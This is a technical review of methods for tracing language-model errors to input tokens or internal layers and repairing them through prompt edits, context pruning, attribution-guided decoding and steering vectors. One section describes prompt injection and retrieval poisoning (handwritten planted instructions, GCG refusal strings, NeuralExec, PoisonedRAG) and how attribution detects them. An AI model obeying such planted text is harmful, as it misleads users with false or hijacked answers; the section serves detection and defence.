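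Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, linked failures instead to too much attention to instructions. They took problems that a model had solved, added instructions describing features of its own correct solution, such as a method or a keyword, and asked it to solve the problems again. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5 then solved only 96.7% of the mathematics problems and 85.0% of the questions that required combining several facts. In mathematics tests on seven models, attention to the added instructions was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end.

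Some of the loss comes from the longer text rather than the instructions. Qwen2.5-7B solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems with the added instructions, but only 92.7% when Qi and colleagues instead reworded each problem to the same length. The extra length therefore accounted for about half the loss. It also accounted for roughly half or more of the loss in four of the other five models tested, but only about a fifth in GLM-Z1-32B.

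The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues counted broken instructions, while Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, models included the required keywords over 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems. So an instruction can have too little influence on one answer and distract the model from the main task in another. Both groups measured attention without changing it, so neither result proves that attention caused the failures.

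### Causes inside the network

Tan and colleagues studied 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and in 23 of them the input scores gave no clue. At least 6 of the 23 must have come from IFEval or EvalPlus, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics. For these 23 cases, the team built attribution graphs, which follow the score from layer to layer. Each node is the model's internal state at one token in one layer, and each link shows how much of the score passed between two states.

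A graph helped with a failure on a prompt that asked for two names for a new tonic. The model had to write "brand" before each name and put the name in double angle brackets. The prompt then said "First repeat the request above word for word" and asked for the answer after that. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly, but then kept copying and wrote "First" instead of starting its answer. The contrast token was a pair of opening brackets.

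The word "First" in the prompt had a large positive score, and "brackets" and the bracket symbols had large negative ones. The map therefore showed evidence on both sides, but not why "First" won by a logit difference of 5.25, which makes it about 190 times as probable as the brackets. In the graph, the two sides' scores grew at similar rates until layer 16, where the brackets' score rose from 6.7 to 14.0 in absolute size and overtook that of "First". After that, "First" made three large contributions to the final position, in layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets made two, in layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended up ahead.

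The graph shows the layers where the model's preference shifted but not why it shifted, and the study doesn't report testing whether changing those layers would change the answer. The input map arguably already contained the main clue, because we would expect a high score on "First" if the model keeps copying. The choice of contrast token is also debatable, since the request puts "brand" before each bracketed name.

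Neither the input scores nor the graph explained why Qwen3-0.6B got the second decimal of 1.0175^20 wrong. High scores on 1.0175 and 20 wouldn't explain the error, because a correct calculation depends on the same numbers. The graph adds up all the numbers in an internal state to get one score, so it can show that information about the exponent reached the final position but not what the model calculated from it. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead.

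Research on simpler arithmetic also points to internal causes. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models compute arithmetic results in their last feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. When small Qwen models got one of the last digits wrong, the digit they gave was usually still odd or even as it should have been. Errors in the leading digits were more often off by one because of a faulty carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces carry errors in addition problems to internal states that drift between the stable positions for neighbouring results. The error in the power is also off by one, but that is weak evidence of a shared cause.

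Some arithmetic errors arise partly from how the input is split into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that GPT models make some errors because they read several digits as one token, and the digits of the two numbers don't line up. It cites earlier work in which adding separators to the numbers made GPT-4 more accurate. Scoring each token wouldn't reveal this cause, because the scores are assigned after the text has been split.

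In another MATH case, the graph showed that the start token and other internal biases drove the wrong choice, and that the model's written reasoning contributed very little. An input map that greys out the start token can't show this.

Tan and colleagues also looked for types of failure in the shapes of the 23 graphs but found no clear groups. Other researchers use such graphs to predict whether an output is wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to judge reasoning steps from the structure of their graphs, and *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies the idea to generated programs. Someone could use such a classifier to choose which step to inspect, but it wouldn't by itself identify the source of the error.

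### Larger models and later checkpoints

To see how scores change with model size, Tan and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B's IFEval failures to Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, keeping the same error and contrast tokens. The larger models preferred the contrast token in most cases. The researchers divided each input into the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far, and all three parts had lower scores in the larger models. The instruction's average score fell from zero or above to clearly negative. In the cases the larger models still got wrong, the scores barely changed with size.

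They conclude that larger models improve because they take more account of what the user asked. The evidence fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. AttnLRP divides up the logit difference, so the scores should generally fall when that difference falls, whatever the reason. The drop in the instruction's score is more informative, but the other two parts' scores fell as well. A better test would be to remove the instruction and see whether the larger models lose their advantage.

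The choice of cases also favours the larger models, because it includes only errors that the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made, so any case that it got right and a larger model got wrong would be missing. The pattern has exceptions too. In one MATH case, the average score across layers fell from 0.69 in the 0.6B model to −1.29 in the 1.7B model, but leaned towards the error again in the 4B model, at 0.17, before falling to −0.04 in the 8B model.

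Tan and colleagues took IFEval failures from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, saved after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and scored the same cases in later versions. The average logit difference fell steadily. The largest change in the scores came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and another came between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Both were mainly changes in the scores for the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's score fell more gradually. Training on pairs of better and worse answers then lowered all three scores further, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed them less.

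Since all these cases were failures at step 1,000, some improvement was likely anyway. The results also count changes in the preferred token at one position in a text that an earlier or smaller model began. They don't show that the later or larger model would write a correct answer.

### How many failures attribution explains

Attribution can explain a failure only if the failure has a usable token pair, which was true of about a fifth of failures on three of the benchmarks and two fifths on MATH. In their first round of labelling, the annotators found a visible cause, either in the input scores or in the graph, in 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. If the same proportions hold for all usable pairs, the method explained roughly 18% of all IFEval failures, 12% of EvalPlus failures and 13% of MATH failures.

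These estimates apply to Qwen3-0.6B, which is far weaker than frontier models, and the GAIA2 failures came from a model with only 4 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer of the errors that attribution explained best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, followed 93.5% of IFEval's instructions in tests by Qi and colleagues, and its failures may have quite different causes.

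## Repairing an answer by changing the input

Once someone has traced an error to part of the prompt, the simplest repair is to change that part and ask again. This works in an ordinary chat window, and an application can keep the improved prompt for later users. The right change depends on the cause of the error, and an edit that helps with one kind of error can make another kind worse.

### Matching the edit to the cause

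| Likely cause | What to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A source misled the model | Reword the source or remove it | The answer may need something else in that source |
| The model neglected a source | Repeat the source or move it next to the question | Other instructions may get less weight |
| The information was missing | Add it | The model may still prefer what it learned in training |
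| The model miscalculated | Leave the sources alone and change how the model does the calculation | Deleting correct numbers makes the answer worse |

In the museum example, deleting sentence B makes the model prefer "1962" to "1987". But sentence B is true, and a user who also asks about the new wing needs it. Rewording it as "The museum added a new wing in 1987" keeps the fact and removes the word "opened", which may have drawn the model to the wrong year. One could also reword the question to ask when the museum first opened to the public.

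When a model neglects a source that is already in the prompt, the aim is to make that source harder to miss. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often struggle to use relevant information inside long contexts. It may therefore help to move a neglected sentence from the middle of a long document to beside the question, or to cut the text around it, which is the idea behind context pruning.

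When no source caused the error, the prompt may lack the right information. Adding it can work very well, but not always. When Walters and colleagues put the right web page in the prompt, the smaller of two models still made half of its original errors.

This kind of repair can easily mislead, because the edit may simply supply the answer. Someone who knows that the museum opened in 1962 can add "The answer is 1962" to the prompt, and the model will probably give that date. If the prompt will be used for other questions, a better test is to try the edit on similar questions whose answers it doesn't contain. The test should include some questions that the model answered correctly before, because an edit can make those answers wrong.

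### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

Tan and colleagues chose 60 failures at random from their four benchmarks and ranked the input tokens by attribution score. They counted how many of the top tokens they had to mask before the model stopped ranking the error token first. The results look like repair rates but measure something weaker, because the token that replaces the error may also be wrong. They compared AttnLRP with the plain gradient and with CP-LRP, an earlier version of LRP that treats attention weights as fixed.

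With AttnLRP, masking an average of 1.7 tokens displaced the error token in all 60 cases. CP-LRP also succeeded in every case, with an average of 2.0 tokens. The gradient succeeded in 58 cases (96.7%), with an average of 3.7 tokens. The two LRP methods did about equally well, and Tan and colleagues say either would suit this kind of diagnosis.

Tan and colleagues call these success rates "fix rates", but a "fix" is only a token flip. They didn't check whether the contrast token ranked first or have the model finish its answer. A perfect fix rate therefore doesn't show how many answers became correct.

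Tan and colleagues also don't say how many of the 60 cases came from each benchmark, or whether they drew them from all 926 failures or only from those with a usable pair of tokens. The second seems more likely, since their method needs a pair to compute the scores. In that case, the result applies to only about a fifth of the failures, those where a single token made the difference.

The missing breakdown matters because the inputs differ so much in length, averaging 54 tokens on IFEval and 12,374 on GAIA2. Masking two of 54 tokens substantially changes a short request, and might sometimes stop the model from producing the error token even if the two were chosen at random. Finding two decisive tokens among 12,000 would be much more impressive. A comparison with random masking would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the experiment doesn't include one. It does show that LRP found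 decisive tokens sooner than the gradient, which needed about twice as many tokens.

A user may be unable to edit even a decisive token, because some of the tokens with the highest attribution may be in the model's own unfinished answer. Changing those requires control over how the model generates text.

Masking two tokens can flip an answer even when other tokens also contributed to the error. Excluding special tokens such as message markers, the ten highest-scoring tokens held on average about 52% of the total score with AttnLRP and about 44% with the gradient, so roughly half the score was spread over the rest of the input. Removing a small part of the support for an error can be enough to put another output token ahead.

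A flip can defeat the purpose of the request. In the travel itinerary that was supposed to have no commas, AttnLRP gave high importance to the word "commas" in the instruction. If that score was positive, masking the word might lead the model to write "and" instead of a comma, which would count as a fix. But the instruction would no longer specify what was forbidden, so the model would have no reason to avoid commas in the rest of the itinerary and would probably write one within a line or two.

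A better edit would keep the requirement but express it differently. The user could repeat the rule at the end of the request, or ask for short lines that each end in a full stop. The second option doesn't mention commas, which could help because naming a forbidden word sometimes makes a model more likely to use it.

Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores in roughly this way, to find parts of a prompt worth refining. This is sensible, but the masking experiment doesn't test it, because nobody rewrote the prompts. A direct test would involve rewriting the high-scoring parts, having the model write complete new answers, and grading them with the benchmarks' own tests. It would also need a control group of prompts with other parts rewritten.

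### Context pruning

Masking removes the highest-scoring parts of the input. Context pruning does the opposite: it keeps the highest-scoring sources and removes everything else. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it in 2024 as a use for ContextCite. The procedure is:

1. Generate an answer from the whole context.
2. Score each source by how much it contributed to that answer.
3. Keep the k highest-scoring sources and delete the rest.
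4. Ask the same question again with the shorter context.

A model may find the right passage but misread it because of the irrelevant text around it, so the second attempt gives it less of that text. The procedure doesn't use the correct answer, so an application could run it on every question without knowing which answers are wrong.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 random questions from each of two datasets. In HotpotQA, the model gets several short documents and must combine facts from two of them. One question asks which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. One document mentions that Steven Wilson has worked with the band, and another gives the release date of his album *Grace for Drowning*. The other dataset, Natural Questions, pairs each question that someone typed into Google with a complete Wikipedia article.

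They measured the answers by F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. If the correct answer is "1962" and the model writes "in 1962", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 can therefore rise because the model drops extra words, even if no wrong answer becomes right.

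The table shows how F1 changed compared with using the whole context.

| Top sentences selected (k) | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3% | |
| 2 | +2.7% | |
| 4 | +3.1% | −0.4% |
| 8 | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 16 | 0.0% | +1.2% |
| 32 | | +1.3% |
| 64 | | +0.6% |
| 128 | | −0.1% |

It isn't clear whether these are percentages of the original score or percentage points, but the gains are modest either way. On HotpotQA, the F1 with the whole context was around 0.6, so pruning at the best setting made up less than a tenth of the 0.4 needed for a perfect score. The gains on Natural Questions are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

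The best number of sentences to select was 4 on one dataset and 32 on the other, so a user can't simply copy a setting from one task to another. A single sentence is often too little for HotpotQA, because the answer depends on two documents. A Natural Questions article has about 103 sentences on average, so selecting 128 usually keeps the entire article and changes nothing.

The model also received different kinds of context on the two datasets. On HotpotQA, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept every document that contained a top sentence, so selecting four sentences could keep up to four documents. On Natural Questions, they kept only the sentences themselves. A sentence can change meaning when the sentences around it are removed, as in their example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If pruning deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" seems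 to refer to John. Keeping whole paragraphs avoids most of these changes in meaning but leaves more irrelevant text in place.

These results don't show how often pruning repairs a wrong answer, because the averages cover all the questions, including those the model had already answered correctly. Suppose pruning produces 31 more right answers per 1,000 questions. It might have repaired 31 wrong answers and broken no right ones, or repaired 100 and broken 69. The net gain matters for an application that prunes every context. Someone who already knows an answer is wrong doesn't risk breaking a right one, so the number of repairs matters more to them, and it could be much higher than the net gain.

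In 2025, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AT2 on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, this time treating each whole passage as a source. They compared AT2 with the ContextCite approach using 32 ablations, and with a simple average of the model's attention weights. For reference, they also reported the model's F1 with the whole context and with only the two passages that contained the answer. They call the second an oracle because a real user doesn't know which passages contain the answer.

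The model scored substantially higher with the oracle context than with the whole context. Both contained the right information, so this confirms that the irrelevant passages were causing errors. Pruning with AT2 also raised F1, and by more than either of the other methods did. The comparison favours AT2 somewhat, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues had trained it on HotpotQA examples, while the other two methods had no such training.

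AT2's larger advantage is its much lower cost per answer, which makes it more practical for an application that prunes every question.

### When pruning keeps the cause

It seems odd that pruning helps, because the scores show which sources led to the original answer. If that answer is wrong, pruning may keep the sources that caused the mistake.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of error. In the first, the model relies on the right sources but misreads them because of distracting text. Pruning can help by removing the distraction. In the second, the model relies on the wrong sources, so pruning keeps those and may delete the right ones. They infer from the overall improvement that the first kind occurs, but they didn't measure how common each kind is.

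The museum answer is an error of the second kind. Leave-one-out ranked sentence B first, the café sentence second and sentence A, which contains the right answer, last. Pruning by these scores gives the following results:

| Sentences kept | Contents | Logit difference ("1987" − "1962") |
|---|---|---|
| All three | A, B and C | 2.0 |
| Top two | B and C | 3.0 |
| Top one | B | 3.2 |

Pruning makes the error worse at every setting. With the full prompt, "1987" is about 7 times as probable as "1962", and cutting the prompt to sentence B alone raises this to about 25 times. The model will still give the wrong answer, and the prompt no longer contains the only sentence that could have corrected it.

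Part of the problem is that these scores explain the difference between the two years. That difference is the right target for finding sentences to remove, but a poor one for choosing which to keep, because the evidence for the right answer ranks last. ContextCite normally explains the probability of the answer as written, so sentence A might get a positive score for making "The museum opened in" more likely, and pruning might keep it. Keeping it wouldn't repair the answer either. With sentences A and B in the prompt, the logit difference is still 1.9 because the café was not the distraction.

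Someone who knows the right answer could reverse the contrastive scores and keep the sources that favour "1962". The model would then very probably give the right year. This can confirm a diagnosis, but because it uses the answer to choose the evidence, it doesn't show that the method would work on a question whose answer is unknown.

As a simple precaution, a user can generate two new answers, one from only the top sources and one from everything else. If the first is right, irrelevant text was probably the problem. If the second is right, one of the top sources probably misled the model. If both are wrong, the cause may be missing knowledge or a faulty calculation, or the right answer may depend on sources from both groups. A user who doesn't know the right answer can only see whether the two answers differ, but a difference is a good reason to read the few top sources closely.

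Reading the top sources can be partly automated. In another experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B its own answer and the top sources for that answer, then asked whether the sources supported it. They used the probability of "yes" as a score for how likely the answer was to be correct. They evaluated these scores using AUC, the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Showing the model only the top sources instead of the whole context raised the AUC by up to 5.0% on HotpotQA and 4.8% on Natural Questions.

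The AUC was still only around 0.6 on HotpotQA and 0.7 on Natural Questions, so the check misses many errors. It also can't detect a false source. If a web page wrongly states that the museum opened in 1987, the page supports the wrong answer, and a careful reader with no other evidence would accept that answer.

### Adding the scores to the prompt

An older approach leaves the sources unchanged and uses attribution scores to write hints. AMPLIFY (2023) starts with a few example questions and their correct answers. It uses a smaller model to find which words in each example matter most for the correct answer, then writes a sentence that names them as clues. The larger model receives the examples with these sentences before it answers a new question. Self-AMPLIFY (2024) applies the same idea to small models but computes the scores with the model that will answer, so it doesn't need a second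 one.

Both methods aim to make a model more accurate on new questions. Neither starts from a particular wrong answer or looks for its cause, so higher average accuracy doesn't show that the highlighted words would repair a given error. The hints might also help just because they give the model a format to follow. Comparing them with hints that name random words from the same examples would test this.

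For debugging, one could adapt the idea by adding a note that points to the neglected source, for example that the question is about the original building, not the wing. But the note would come from a person's diagnosis, not from the scores alone.

### Finding planted and corrupted text

Removing a source is most clearly the right repair when the source shouldn't have been in the prompt. An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page for a model to follow, or add false passages to the documents that an application searches. A joke can also mislead a model by accident. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce after a user asked about cheese that wouldn't stick. One of the texts it had retrieved was a joke comment from Reddit.

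Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find planted text in three settings. In the first, they wrote instructions by hand and inserted them into Wikipedia articles. In the second, they used an algorithm called GCG to search for a string of characters that would make the model refuse to summarise an article. In the third, they used NeuralExec, which wraps an instruction in text optimised to make models follow it.

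| Attack | Model | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| GCG | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| NeuralExec | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

The paper's main text reports a first-place rate above 95% for both handwritten and optimized attacks, which doesn't match the first two rows. The overall rate is about 95%, mainly because NeuralExec accounts for 91 of the 133 cases. The two smaller tests have too few cases to give precise rates. GCG succeeded in only about 2% of 1,000 attempts, so its 22 cases may also be unusual.

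In one of the misses, a planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about the Japanese player Yukio Akakariyama. The model wrote a mostly ordinary description of him and added a false claim about 10-ball. ContextCite ranked the instruction in the top three but not first. This is understandable if the scores covered the whole answer, since most of it came from the genuine article. Scoring only the words about 10-ball would trace that error better.

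In another case, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, a town in New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted string. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but they also found that the model refused to discuss the topic even without the planted string, so ContextCite may well have found the real cause. Deleting only the planted string would have led to another refusal.

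Long contexts make the search more expensive, and Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to narrow it down in stages. Suppose that a context contains 200 passages and one wants the four that contributed most to the answer:

1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the answer.
3. Keep the four highest-scoring groups and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half, which gives eight smaller groups, and score them again.
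5. Repeat until four single passages remain.

This takes at most six rounds, so there are at most 48 groups to score instead of 200 separate passages. Each score may still take several runs of the model, depending on the attribution method. Discarding a group also discards every passage in it, so later rounds cannot correct a mistake made in an early one.

Wang and colleagues also changed how they compute the scores. Shapley values average a passage's effect over many combinations of other passages, but a passage may matter in only a few of them. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the prompt also says that Bob is taller than Charlie. Averaging over all combinations dilutes this effect, so TracLLM averages only each passage's largest effects, for instance the top 20%. It can also combine several attribution methods by taking the highest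 score any of them gives a passage. Both choices make TracLLM less likely to overlook an important passage, although taking the highest values could also make it more likely to flag a harmless one.

The TracLLM paper reports tests on six datasets, six models and 13 kinds of attack. On Natural Questions, TracLLM found 89% of the false passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had added to a searchable collection. It also found the joke comments in tests based on the pizza incident. Asking the model to cite its sources was unreliable under attack, because an attacker can plant an instruction to cite something else.

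TracLLM found 89% of the planted texts, but the share of answers that deleting those texts would repair may be quite different. Suppose an attacker plants five passages with the same false claim, and the method has an independent 89% chance of finding each one. It will find all five only about 56% of the time. Otherwise at least one remains, which may be enough to keep the answer wrong. Real detections are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but one still has to generate the answer again after removing the passages to check whether it is correct.

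Deleting a passage from the prompt leaves it in the collection. The next search may retrieve it again or return another planted passage instead. A lasting repair requires removing the passage from the collection, checking for near-copies, and repeating the search before asking the question again. The new search also needs to return a passage with the right answer, because otherwise the model may have to guess.

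Planted text is probably easier to trace than the causes of most ordinary mistakes. An attack succeeds because one piece of text has a strong effect on the answer, which is what attribution methods measure. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong year, may instead result from several weak influences, or from a sentence that the model should have used and didn't. Someone also has to read the flagged text before deleting it, since every prompt has a highest-scoring source, and it is usually harmless.

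## Repairing an answer by steering generation

If a source misled the model, one can delete or reword it. An instruction that had too little influence is harder to fix because it is already in the prompt. Repeating it sometimes helps. If it doesn't, one can leave the prompt unchanged and steer the model while it writes.

Some steering methods change the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token, which changes its logits. Others leave the logits as they are and change which candidate token goes into the answer. In the museum example, a method that changes the activations could give "1962" a higher logit than "1987". A method that changes only the choice of token would select "1962" by some other criterion.

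Someone who knows that the museum opened in 1962 can write "1962" into the unfinished answer and let the model continue, without using either kind of method. Steering is useful only if it also corrects answers that nobody has checked, so researchers test it on whole benchmarks instead of on single known errors.

### Picking the token that the instruction favours

Komorowski, Golimblevskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Decoding*, use attribution to choose each token of the answer. Before the model starts, someone marks a region of the input that should have more influence, such as the instruction. The method then repeats these steps for every token:

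1. Run the model as usual to get the probability of each possible next token.
2. Take the five most probable tokens and drop any with a probability below 5%.
3. Compute attribution scores for each remaining candidate's logit with AttnLRP, and add up the scores that fall on the marked region.
4. Write the candidate with the highest total, even if another candidate is more probable.

Comparing two candidates in this way gives the same result as attributing their logit difference to the region. The method therefore performs contrastive attribution at every token, so nobody has to find an error token first.

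The result depends heavily on the region. The table shows the method applied to the museum prompt, using the simple sums from the discussion of contrast tokens.

| Region | Total for "1987" | Total for "1962" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 1 | 1.5 | "1962" |
| All three sentences | 4 | 2 | "1987" |

Marking the whole context doesn't correct the error, because it also marks the misleading sentence. To correct it, someone has to know that sentence A is the neglected source. This is easier with instructions, since an application can usually identify which part of its prompt contains them.

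Komorowski and colleagues tested the method on IHEval, a version of IFEval that puts the instructions in the system prompt and the task in the user's message. GPT-4o judged the quality of each answer using yes-or-no questions. In one example, Llama 3.1 had to write a riddle about embroidery that included the words "afternoon" and "distressed" and used no commas. Without guidance, it left out "distressed". With guidance at every token, it followed the instructions but wrote one long, rambling sentence that contained no riddle.

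The researchers therefore also tried guiding the model only when it was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely:

H = −Σ p(token) × log p(token)

The threshold was 1.734, which about a fifth of Llama's tokens on IHEval exceeded. Below it, the model wrote its most probable token. With this restriction, Llama wrote a proper riddle that followed all the instructions.

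| Model | Guidance | Followed every instruction | Quality of those answers | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 66.0% | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| | Every token | 79.1% | 73.2% | 57.9% |
| | When uncertain | 74.5% | 76.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 63.2% | 74.1% | 46.8% |
| | Every token | 70.1% | 67.4% | 47.2% |
| | When uncertain | 70.4% | 70.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 84.7% | 82.3% | 69.7% |
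| | Every token | 86.0% | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| | When uncertain | 86.7% | 81.4% | 70.6% |

Llama gained 13.1 points with guidance at every token, so the guidance fixed at least 38% of the answers that had broken an instruction. The share is higher if guidance also caused some good answers to break one. For Gemma, the minimum is about 8%.

The last column counts both the instructions and the task, so it is closer to what a user cares about. The gains there are much smaller, and Gemma's result fell with guidance at every token. The quality scores may exaggerate the harm from guidance, because they cover only answers that followed every instruction. The guided model's score therefore includes harder prompts on which the unguided model had failed.

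Another example shows that an answer can satisfy its instructions and still be poor. Llama had to rewrite "The boots are warm but a little uncomfortable" as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. When guided only where it was uncertain, Llama used enough placeholders, but one sentence read "[name] them to be a bit [adjective3] at times", with a placeholder where the verb should be. The email also never said that the boots were warm or uncomfortable. The unguided email had replaced those words with placeholders too, so guidance corrected the number of placeholders without restoring the missing content.

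### Which errors this can reach

The method can only write a token that is among its candidates, and each candidate needs a probability of at least 5%. It therefore can't correct an error if the error token is more than 19 times as probable as the contrast token, a logit difference of about 2.9. It could correct the museum error, which had a difference of 2, but not the failure in which Qwen3-0.6B kept copying the prompt and wrote "First", which had a difference of 5.25.

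Guiding only uncertain tokens leaves more errors uncorrected. If "1987" and "1962" are the only likely years, the entropy at that position is about 0.37, far below the threshold, so the model would write "1987" without any guidance. This version therefore preserves quality partly by not correcting confident errors.

The method also works only if the instruction influences the model in the right direction. An instruction that forbids a word should give that word a negative score. When Llama had to write a story about commandos without using "night", the instruction gave "night" a negative score, and the method chose "training" instead. But in the IFEval failures that Tan and colleagues studied, the instruction on average did not oppose the error and may have favoured it. Choosing the candidate with the most support from the instruction would tend to keep such an error. The method can amplify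 an instruction that the model follows too weakly, but it can't correct one that has the opposite of its intended effect.

The result also depends on the attribution method. With gradient × input instead of AttnLRP, guidance at every token raised Llama's result from 66.0% to only 70.8% and lowered Gemma's from 84.7% to 80.6%.

Komorowski and colleagues also compared their method with context-aware decoding, an earlier method that runs the model with and without the instruction and combines the two logits for each token:

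new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the instruction − α × logit without it

With α = 1, the value they used, this adds the instruction's leave-one-out score to each token's usual logit, so it also steers by attribution, but with ablation instead of a backward pass. On IHEval, it raised the rate at which Llama followed every instruction to 73.9%, but the product of that rate and quality stayed at 53.7%. Gemma did worse on both measures than it did without guidance.

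In the museum example, context-aware decoding could be applied to sentence A. The logit difference is 2.0 with the sentence and 3.0 without it, so the new difference is 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0. "1987" still has the higher logit, but by a smaller margin. Attribution-Guided Decoding would switch to "1962" because it doesn't use the size of the logits once a token has qualified as a candidate. It can therefore correct larger errors, but is also more likely to replace a good token with a worse one.

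### Drawing the answer from a document

The marked region can also be a document that contains the answer. For questions from HotpotQA, guiding the models towards this document raised Llama's recall from 52.4% to 59.8%, Qwen's from 55.1% to 58.4%, and Gemma's from 42.5% to 43.5%. On Natural Questions, recall rose by 1.0 to 4.4 points. Recall ignores extra words, so a museum answer that gave both years would get a full score. The results therefore show that models included the right information more often, but not that they stopped adding wrong information.

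For questions asked without a document, Komorowski and colleagues guided models towards attention heads that seem to hold knowledge from training, instead of towards part of the input. Llama's recall rose from 34.6% to 39.6% on HotpotQA but fell slightly, from 63.6% to 63.0%, on Natural Questions. Gains were smaller and less consistent for the other two models. Marking a document worked more reliably and is also more useful for tracing an error to the prompt.

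The method needs one backward pass for each candidate, so a single token can take up to five passes and a 300-token answer up to 1,500. Many tokens have fewer than five serious candidates, which lowers the total, and guiding only uncertain tokens lowers it further. Komorowski and colleagues counted backward passes but didn't report how much longer an answer takes to write.

### Building a steering vector

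Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use attribution before generation instead of during it. Their method, GrAInS, works out in advance how to change a model's activations and then applies the same change to every answer. It starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one dispreferred, such as a true answer and a common misconception. The procedure has five steps:

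1. For each question x, compute how strongly the model prefers the good answer:

   f(x) = log P(preferred answer | x) − log P(dispreferred answer | x)

2. Use integrated gradients to score each input token's effect on f. Take the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative scores.

3. Replace the positive tokens with neutral ones, run the model again, and record how its internal state at the last token changes in each layer. Do the same for the negative tokens:

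   δ⁺ = h(x) − h(x without the positive tokens)
   δ⁻ = h(x) − h(x without the negative tokens)

4. Repeat this for 50 questions. In each layer, use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce all the δ⁺ to one direction v⁺ and all the δ⁻ to one direction v⁻. The steering vector is v = v⁺ − v⁻.

5. When the model writes a new answer, add v to its internal state at every token and in every layer, then rescale the state to its original length:

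   new h = (h + λv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h + λv‖

The number λ sets the strength of the steering. The rescaling keeps the size of the internal state fixed, so steering changes only its direction, which should reduce damage to unrelated abilities.

In the museum example, the preferred answer would give 1962 and the dispreferred one 1987. The positive tokens would probably include "1962" in sentence A, and the negative ones "1987" in sentence B. A vector built from this question alone might only push the model from one year towards the other, which wouldn't help with any other question. GrAInS uses many questions to try to extract what they have in common, such as reliance on the relevant sentence. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 53.7% with 10 examples, 59.1% with 50 and 59.6% with 100. GrAInS therefore suits recurring types of error rather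 than single wrong answers.

Nguyen and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA, Toxigen (which covers toxic language), and FaithEval (which tests whether a model keeps to the context it is given).

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | With GrAInS | Qwen2.5-7B | With GrAInS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 34.2% | 47.4% | 51.4% | 59.9% |
| Toxigen | 51.2% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
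| FaithEval | 68.0% | 70.9% | 59.9% | 64.8% |

The gains were smallest on FaithEval, the most relevant test for errors in handling a prompt. Multiple-choice accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model would write a correct answer in its own words. When Llama wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, the share closer in wording to a correct answer than to an incorrect one rose from 38.2% to 47.9%.

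To see how much attribution contributes, Nguyen and colleagues built vectors from randomly chosen tokens and compared the results for Llama:

| Tokens used for the vector | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% |
| Chosen by plain gradient | 41.7% | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 47.4% | 60.9% | 70.9% |

On TruthfulQA, steering with random tokens gave about a third of the full gain, so some of the improvement comes from steering in general. On FaithEval, random tokens made the model slightly worse, while tokens chosen by attribution made it better. This is good evidence that the attribution scores identify tokens that matter. The gain from random tokens on Toxigen is uncertain because the paper gives Llama's accuracy without steering as 51.2% in one table and 48.1% in another.

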